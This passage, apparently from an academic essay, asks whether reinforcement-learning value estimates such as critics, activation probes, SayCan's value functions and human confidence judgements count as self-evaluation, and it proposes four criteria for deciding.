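For a whole benchmark, the pooled AUROC is

A_pool = w A_within + (1 − w) A_cross

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same agent and task. In the example w is 0.18, but in the study's main datasets it was below 0.0007. Improving the within-task AUROC from chance to perfect would therefore raise the pooled figure by less than 0.0004. In one dataset of about 80,000 attempts, a predictor that used only each agent's failure rate on each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500.

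Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call this failure rate "task difficulty", although it measures how often the agent fails, not how hard people rate the task. One minus this rate estimates V^π at the start of the task. All attempts begin in the same state, so a correct estimate of V^π gives them the same value there and scores 0.5 within the task. The within-task score becomes informative only after the attempts have diverged.

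The study therefore tested probes while agents were working. Two open models had made ten attempts at each of 500 software tasks. The researchers trained linear probes on activations from several layers after one, three, five and ten turns, and compared attempts at the same task. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. Only one combination of layer and turn was significantly above chance, at 0.551. For the second model, the data could rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weak signal of 0.53.

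These low scores don't show that the probes misjudged V^π, because the outcomes may have still been largely undecided so early. Suppose that after five turns, half the attempts at a task have a 55% chance of success and the other half 45%. Even a predictor that output these chances exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.55. To test whether the probes misjudged V^π, researchers would need to run many continuations from the same intermediate points, as Wang and colleagues did for PPO critics.

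Predictors based on the agents' visible behaviour improved with more turns. In one dataset, their within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. They also worked better for weaker agents, possibly because strong agents recover from more of their early mistakes. Among 17 models in another dataset, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest.

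Probes for mathematical reasoning have the same weakness. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite Bulut's *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), in which a probe predicted correctness well across problems but did little better than chance among attempts at the same problem. A probe adjusted for each problem's average did detect a modest signal later in the answers.

Xu and colleagues have more positive evidence from within an answer. They trained a second kind of probe to predict how much each paragraph changed the model's chance of success, which they estimated from repeated continuations. They then had the model write four candidates for each next step and kept the one with the highest predicted change. Accuracy on mathematics problems averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when they chose among the candidates at random. All four candidates continue the same text, so the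 difficulty of the question can't explain the gain. But they used the best layer for each result, and they trained the probe only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, so it may be much less accurate for ordinary steps.

Even information about a whole task may not be specific to one agent. The two models' success rates across the 500 software tasks correlated at 0.86, so a probe could predict one model's results fairly well by detecting which tasks are hard for similar models. A stricter test would use only tasks on which the two models' success rates differ widely.

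### Decodable information and estimates in use

Researchers train a probe on records of what the model got right and wrong, so some of the information in the probe's predictions may come from those records rather than the model's activations. Suppose a model solves 90% of algebra questions and 30% of geometry questions, and its activations encode only a question's subject. A probe trained on these results would learn to output 0.9 for algebra and 0.3 for geometry. These would be good estimates, but the probe would have learned the success rates from the records.

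Something similar could easily happen with the software agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a probe could use an agent's activations to identify almost perfectly which repository it was working on. If an agent succeeds more often in some repositories than in others, a probe can predict success from the repository's identity, even if nothing in the network represents success.

As with the CoinRun critic, a better test would change the model's competence without retraining the probe. If further training raised the model's success in geometry from 30% to 90%, a probe that relied on the problem's subject would still output 0.3. A probe that read the model's own estimate could output a higher number, if the model still stored that estimate in the same way. POISE doesn't test this because it refits the probe at every step. Xu and colleagues note that their probes may need refreshing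 when the policy changes substantially.

Even if the activations did contain an estimate of the model's own success, the model might not use it. In POISE, the training algorithm uses the probe's output, and the language model never receives it. Lugoloobi and colleagues also had a separate program use their probes' predictions. It chose among five models and effort levels for each question by weighing the predicted chance of success against the cost. On one mathematics benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost.

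If a model used such an estimate, changing it should alter the model's decisions in a predictable way. For example, lowering the estimate might make the model check its work more often or abandon an approach sooner, without making it worse at arithmetic. Setting value neurons to zero doesn't test this, because the model mostly fails. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the neurons in a targeted way and measuring the effect on the probe's predictions and the model's performance.

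A model's estimate of its chance of success might influence how much it reasons. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer answers to problems that students found harder, and they argue that answer length reflects human difficulty more than the model's own risk of failure. But the answers also became longer as the model's success rate fell, so the finding doesn't establish which of the two the length depends on, or whether the model used an estimate of either.

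In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models directly for their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before the models attempted it. Every model overestimated its overall success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. When the models could accept or decline paid tasks, with a penalty for failure, their decisions were roughly consistent with their stated chances, so overconfidence led them to accept too many. A probe usually avoids this overconfidence on tasks like those it was trained on, because it is trained to predict the model's actual results.

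## Which value estimates count as self-evaluation

Qwen predicted Llama's exam results about as well as Llama did, so accuracy alone doesn't settle whether an agent is evaluating itself. Reinforcement learning has no agreed definition of self-evaluation, but we can split the idea into four criteria and test each one separately:

- The estimate targets this agent's performance.
- It moves when the policy changes and the environment does not.
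- It separates the agent's limits from the situation's.
- The agent uses it.

### Testing the four criteria

Researchers can test whose performance an estimate targets by comparing it with a Monte Carlo estimate that uses the exploration rate, search budget and opponent the agent will have when it acts. They should choose states where the agent does much worse than it could, because V^π and V* are equal for an optimal agent.

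When an agent is close to optimal, sampling noise makes it hard to distinguish its current-policy value from the optimal value. If the agent succeeds 98% of the time where perfect play always succeeds, an estimate from a hundred continuations has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, too large to separate 0.98 from 1 reliably. If the agent succeeds only half the time, the standard error is 5 points but the gap is 50, so a hundred continuations are enough.

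Researchers can test whether the estimate changes with the policy by freezing the estimator and handicapping the agent, while leaving the agent's observations unchanged. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time from some state, and making it act at random on a fifth of its moves lowers that rate to 50%. The estimate should then fall from 0.8 to about 0.5. A frozen critic that receives only the state will always fail this test, because an estimator needs some information about the policy to pass, such as the policy's weights, its recent results or the action it has just chosen.

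Retraining the estimate after the change would spoil the test, because it would show whether the training method can adapt to a new policy, which most methods that learn from the agent's own returns can do. With retraining, a SARSA table would move towards the handicapped walker's value and a Q-learning table would not. That difference shows what each rule learns, but neither table would respond to the handicap while frozen.

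Raising the sampling temperature is a convenient way to handicap a language model. The model picks unlikely tokens more often, and a very high setting ruins most answers. But the temperature takes effect only after the network has computed its activations, so the activations at the end of the question are the same at every setting. A frozen probe that reads them gives the same estimate whether the model goes on to write a sensible answer or gibberish.

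Damaging the network's weights would change the activations, but a probe's output might change simply because its input did. Researchers would also need to make weight changes that don't affect the success rate and check that the estimate stays the same.

We can test whether an estimate separates the agent's limits from the situation's by comparing states that have the same V^π but different shortfalls, such as the two-button state A and the coin-toss state B. An accurate estimate of V^π is the same for both states, so it always fails this test. The agent needs a second estimate, either of V* or of the shortfall. Where nobody can compute V*, a stronger policy's results can serve as a lower bound on it.

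We can test whether an agent uses an estimate by changing only that estimate and checking whether the agent's actions change. Suppose an agent can accept or decline a task, with a reward of 1 for success, -1 for failure and 0 for declining. It should accept if its chance of success is above 0.5, so lowering its internal estimate of that chance from 0.7 to 0.3 should make it decline. Use in training is weaker evidence of self-evaluation. PPO's critic shapes the policy during learning, but a programmer can delete the critic afterwards without changing any of the agent's actions.

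### Learning one's own value but not the alternatives

An agent can forecast its own results correctly and still be wrong about how much better it could do. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves a result called on-policy value convergence. The agent does not know the true environment μ (which was the symbol for the behaviour policy in earlier sections) and predicts what will happen with a learned model ρ. If the model's predictions of the future under the agent's own policy π come to match the true probabilities closely enough, then

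V_ρ^π − V_μ^π → 0

with probability 1 as the agent's history grows. V_ρ^π is the value that the model gives to the agent's policy, and V_μ^π is its true value. A Bayesian agent meets the condition if its prior gives the true environment a probability above zero. The result holds for any policy, good or bad, and also for environments in which the agent never meets the same situation twice.

Leike points out that the theorem does not cover actions the agent never takes. Suppose an agent always pulls the left of two levers, which pays out half the time. Its model gives the right lever a 30% chance of paying out, but the true chance is 90%. After many pulls, the agent correctly estimates the value of its own policy at close to 0.5. It also estimates the optimal value at about 0.5, when the true figure is 0.9, and pulling the left lever will never correct this error. The agent therefore calculates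 a shortfall of about 0 when the true shortfall is 0.4.

This agent computes its value estimate by running its policy through its model, so the estimate would change if the policy did, but it could change in the wrong direction. If a programmer switched the agent to the right lever, the estimate would at first fall to 0.3 while the success rate rose to 90%. A handicap test should therefore check the direction and size of the change.

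Leike notes that agents built to seek information instead of reward learn the value of actions outside their own policy. These agents don't have to balance exploring against collecting reward. Other agents have to give up some reward to learn how far their policy falls short.

### A critic that flags the actor's mistakes

Schaeffer (2021), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Metacognition in Minds and Machines*, proposes using an agent's critic while the agent acts, not only in training. In this agent, the Metacognitive Actor Critic, the actor samples a possible action and the critic estimates its value. The critic flags the action if its estimated advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is negative. If there is time, the actor samples more actions, and the agent carries out the one with the highest estimated value.

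Schaeffer tested the critic on a simple perceptual task. The agent received two streams of noisy numbers, one averaging zero and one averaging higher, and had to pick the higher one. Separate networks supplied the policy, V and Q. The actor chose correctly on only 69% of trials. The critic flagged 48% of the actor's errors, and 62.6% of its flags were correct, twice the overall error rate of 31%. The actor had chosen many of its wrong answers with a probability above 90%, so the critic had learned something that the actor had not.

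The flags had no effect in this experiment because the agent could sample only one action per trial. Each trial had only two possible answers, so reversing every flagged choice would have raised accuracy from 69% to about 75%, correcting errors on 15% of trials and introducing new ones on 9.2%.

Each trial contains a single decision, so the value of an answer doesn't depend on what the agent does later, and Q^π equals Q*. Only V^π depends on the policy. Suppose the actor picks left 90% of the time in a state where left has a 30% chance of being right. Then

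V^π = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34

The critic flags the choice of left because its value, 0.30, is below V^π, which is 0.34. If the actor always picked left, V^π would also be 0.30, and a critic with exact values would not flag the choice even though left would be just as bad. To catch mistakes that the agent always makes, the critic would have to compare the choice with the best available action, which is worth 0.7.

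The critic receives the chosen action as an input, so it might pass some handicap tests without retraining. If noise made the actor choose the wrong side more often, the frozen critic would probably flag more of the actor's choices. Schaeffer proposes an experiment, not yet run, that would add noise to the actor and the critic separately to model findings that some drugs and brain lesions change people's confidence without changing their decisions.

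### A robot that checks which skills will work

In SayCan, value estimates do affect an agent's decisions. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which connects a language model to a kitchen robot with a set of short skills, such as picking up a sponge or going to the table. For each skill, the language model estimates how likely the skill is to be a useful next step, and a value function estimates how likely it is to succeed from the current state. The robot multiplies the two estimates and carries out the skill with the highest product.

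Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot has no sponge in view. Picking up a sponge might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success, a product of 0.06. Finding a sponge might score 0.3 for usefulness and 0.9 for success, a product of 0.27, so the robot looks for one first.

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, the robot chose a suitable plan 84% of the time, compared with 67% when it ignored the value functions. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the kitchen, at 64% compared with 18%. This is good evidence that the robot uses the value functions' estimates.

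It is less clear whose success these value functions estimate. Ahn and colleagues describe the estimate both as a measure of whether a skill is possible in the current state, which is a question about V*, and as a measure of whether the robot will do it if asked, which is a question about V^π.

SayCan's training method suggests that its value function estimates V*. Ahn and colleagues write the value as Q^π in their main text, but they trained it with a method based on *MT-Opt* (2021), a variant of Q-learning designed to estimate the optimal action values. To score a skill, SayCan takes the highest value over the actions available in the current state.

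Such values could still be reasonable forecasts for a robot that always took the action with the highest estimate. But when the robot picked things up, it followed a different policy, trained mainly by imitating 68,000 demonstrations by human operators. Ahn and colleagues used this policy because it succeeded more often than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The value function was trained largely in simulation, on another policy's attempts. If an engineer had replaced the imitation policy with a clumsier one, the estimates for a given camera image would not have changed.

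The researchers also rescaled the values for picking things up, using limits they found by experiment. A raw value of 0.2 or less became 0, a value of 0.5 or more became 1, and 0.35 became 0.5. They set the estimate for putting an object down to 1 in every state and based the estimate for navigation on distance. The robot used these numbers to help rank its skills, but they are not measured success rates.

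In another test, the robot had to open, use and close a drawer. It planned correctly for all 21 requests but completed only 33% of them, because the policy that controlled its arm often failed when it had to perform several skills in a row. An accurate forecast of its success would have averaged about a third. The forecast might not have changed the plan, since the robot had no other way to open the drawer, but the robot could have used it to warn the user. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan can't easily react when a skill fails even though its value is high.

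### How the cases compare

The table applies the four criteria to estimates from all the main cases. The second column assumes that nobody retrains the estimate after the policy changes.

| Estimate | Targets this agent's performance | Moves with the policy | Separates agent's and situation's limits | Agent uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA table on the cliff | Yes | No | No | Yes, to choose moves |
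| Q-learning table on the cliff | Only if the agent acts greedily | No | No | Yes, to choose moves |
| Critic trained with V-trace | Roughly | No | No | Only in training |
| KataGo's value head | Only against a copy of itself | No | No | Yes, in its search |
| CoinRun critic | Yes, in training levels | No | No | Only in training |
| PPO critic for a language model | Yes, but it misses changes within an answer | Only if the text changes | No | Only in training |
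| Value function that receives the policy's weights | Yes | Yes | No | Only in training |
| V₀ | Yes, for the model whose record it receives | Yes, with a new record | No | No, but other programs do |
| Probes on activations | Partly | Not with temperature, otherwise untested | No | No evidence |
| Language models' stated chances | Yes, but too high | Untested | No | Probably, to accept or decline tasks |
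| Metacognitive Actor Critic | Yes | Probably, but untested | Partly | Not in the experiment |
| SayCan's value functions | No, mainly what is possible | No | No | Yes, to choose skills |

None of these estimates meets all four criteria. Almost all fail to separate the agent's limits from the situation's, because they give only one number for each state or action. V₀ can follow a language model's changing results, but the model never receives the estimate. SayCan's robot does rely on its estimates, although they don't describe the policy that controls its arm. A robot could probably combine the two approaches by estimating each skill's chance of success from a record of its own recent attempts.

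### Does only the current-policy value count?

People who agree on every entry in the table could still disagree about whether only V^π, both V^π and V*, or neither counts as self-evaluation.

The best argument for counting V^π as self-evaluation is that only V^π depends on the agent's own policy. A novice and an expert with the same available actions have the same V* in the same state but different current-policy values. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) come close to this view in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* They describe reinforcement learning as alternating between estimating the current policy's performance and changing the policy to improve it, but they don't call the estimate a self-evaluation.

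Fox and Loewenstein also argue that even algorithms without a stored value function need values to learn, which suggests a reply. The REINFORCE algorithm, for example, makes actions more likely if a high return followed them, and that return is a single-sample estimate of Q^π. If every estimate of an agent's own value is a self-evaluation, then an agent evaluates itself whenever its training program adds up the rewards from one episode.

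A defender of this view could accept that self-evaluation is common and often trivial, or could add a requirement, such as that the estimate must come before the outcome or that the agent must use it. With an added requirement, estimating V^π would be necessary for self-evaluation but not sufficient.

### Evaluation without a self

There is also an argument that neither current-policy value nor optimal value counts as self-evaluation. A critic takes a state and returns a number, so it evaluates situations. The policy is fixed and affected the training data, but the critic doesn't have to represent the agent.

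The philosopher John Perry discussed thoughts of this kind in "Thought without Representation" (1986). He imagines people who never leave their region and know of no other. They can say that it is raining, and act accordingly, without thinking of the region as one place among others. The weather in their region makes the remark true or false, but no part of the remark stands for the region. Similarly, people reaching for a cup have to take account of its distance from them, but they can do so without thinking about themselves.

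A critic's estimate of 0.7 has the same structure. It means that this policy succeeds 70% of the time from this state, but a critic that evaluates only one policy doesn't need to represent which policy it is. In Perry's terms, the estimate concerns the agent but is not about it.

The estimate may still have something to do with the agent. Esnaola argues that some philosophers have misread Perry by treating "about" and "concerning" as mutually exclusive. On Esnaola's reading, the unmentioned element is still part of what makes the representation true. Whether an estimate of 0.7 is correct would then depend on how this agent performs, even if the critic doesn't represent the agent.

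The missing element matters when it can vary. If Perry's people started travelling, they would have to say where it was raining. Similarly, a critic needs information about the policy when the policy changes or when the critic has to cover several agents, which is why V₀ needs a record of past results as an input. The handicap test therefore shows whether an estimator has this information or relies on the policy staying the same.

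Researchers who study animals have a similar dispute. In a typical experiment, a monkey judges whether a pattern is dense or sparse, and can give a third response to skip the trial. Monkeys tend to skip the difficult trials, as if they knew they were uncertain. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has defended first-order explanations of this behavior, which refer only to the animal's beliefs about the pattern and the rewards it expects.

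Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and skipping earns 0.2. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so skipping is better whenever p is below 0.6. An agent with accurate action values for the three responses would skip the same trials as an animal that thought about its own uncertainty. Skipping at the right times is therefore weak evidence that an agent represents its own state of mind.

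This explanation requires more than trained associations. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers endorses a critique of associationist explanations of the primate results. He also notes that "metacognition" can mean either any process under executive control or the representation of mental states. An estimate that makes an agent check its work might count as metacognition in the sense of executive control, even if the agent does not represent its own mental states.

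O'Neill (2025) describes an emerging view of human metacognition that sets a higher standard for self-evaluation. On this view, people use a model of themselves to judge how likely a proposition about their own thinking is to be true. An ordinary critic has no such model, so it would not qualify, however accurate it was.

### The case for including the optimal value

V* depends partly on the agent, because it depends on which actions the agent can take. For picking up a can, V* may be 1 for a robot arm with a gripper and 0 for an arm without one. An agent that knew its V* was 0 would know something about itself, namely that practice would not help. An agent also needs both V* and the value of its current policy to calculate its shortfall, which it needs to decide whether to practise, think for longer or give up.

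Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, make a similar separation in a framework for machines that assess their own competence. They treat the expected outcome of the task and the quality of the solver, the algorithm that chooses the agent's actions, as separate factors. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) defines solver quality as a measure of how competent a solver is for a given task. The framework's other three factors are the quality of the agent's model, how well the agent's goals match the user's, and the agent's past experience.

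In the researchers' main example, a delivery truck has to reach its destination without meeting a motorcycle gang that steals doughnuts. Suppose the truck succeeds 60% of the time on each of two road networks, but perfect planning would succeed 95% of the time on one and 61% on the other. A supervisor who knew only the 60% success rate would treat both trips alike. If the supervisor also knew how far the truck fell short of perfect planning on each network, it would make sense to give it more computing time on the first and to consider cancelling the trip on the second.

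This supports including V* in a self-evaluation, but V* alone is not a self-evaluation because it contains no information about the agent's skill. V* is also harder to learn from experience because the agent has to try actions outside its own policy.

### People predicting their own errors

People can often tell when they have made a mistake before they find out the result. In *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning*, 40 people learned to press a button after a particular interval. After each press, they predicted how early or late they had been and rated their confidence in that prediction before receiving feedback. Their predictions were correlated with their actual errors, and the correlation was stronger when they were more confident.

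The researchers suggest that people predict the result of a movement from an internal copy of the command sent to their muscles. A darts player who releases the dart at the wrong angle can predict a miss before the dart lands, and should then blame the throw and not the aim. The study's computer model learned faster when it distinguished between these two kinds of error, and people whose confidence matched the accuracy of their predictions also learned faster.

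A critic that receives only the state can't make such a prediction, because it has no information about the action. Schaeffer designed the Metacognitive Actor Critic, which can make this prediction, partly to explain how people detect their own errors. Brain recordings show a signal that peaks 70 to 110 milliseconds after a wrong response, too soon for it to depend on external feedback.

People are less accurate about their overall performance. Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, asked 29 people to judge which of two boxes contained more dots. People were right 85% of the time on easy tasks and 67% on difficult ones. Feedback made no difference to their accuracy, but they rated their performance lower on tasks without it. They also had to choose the task they had done better on, and their bonus depended on their score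 in the chosen task. They chose a difficult task with feedback 28 percentage points more often than an easy one without it.

This is like a handicap test in reverse, since the estimate changed while performance stayed the same. The estimates were still informative, because people chose easy tasks over difficult ones even when neither gave feedback. If these judgements count as self-evaluation despite their bias, inaccuracy alone doesn't disqualify a critic's estimates either.
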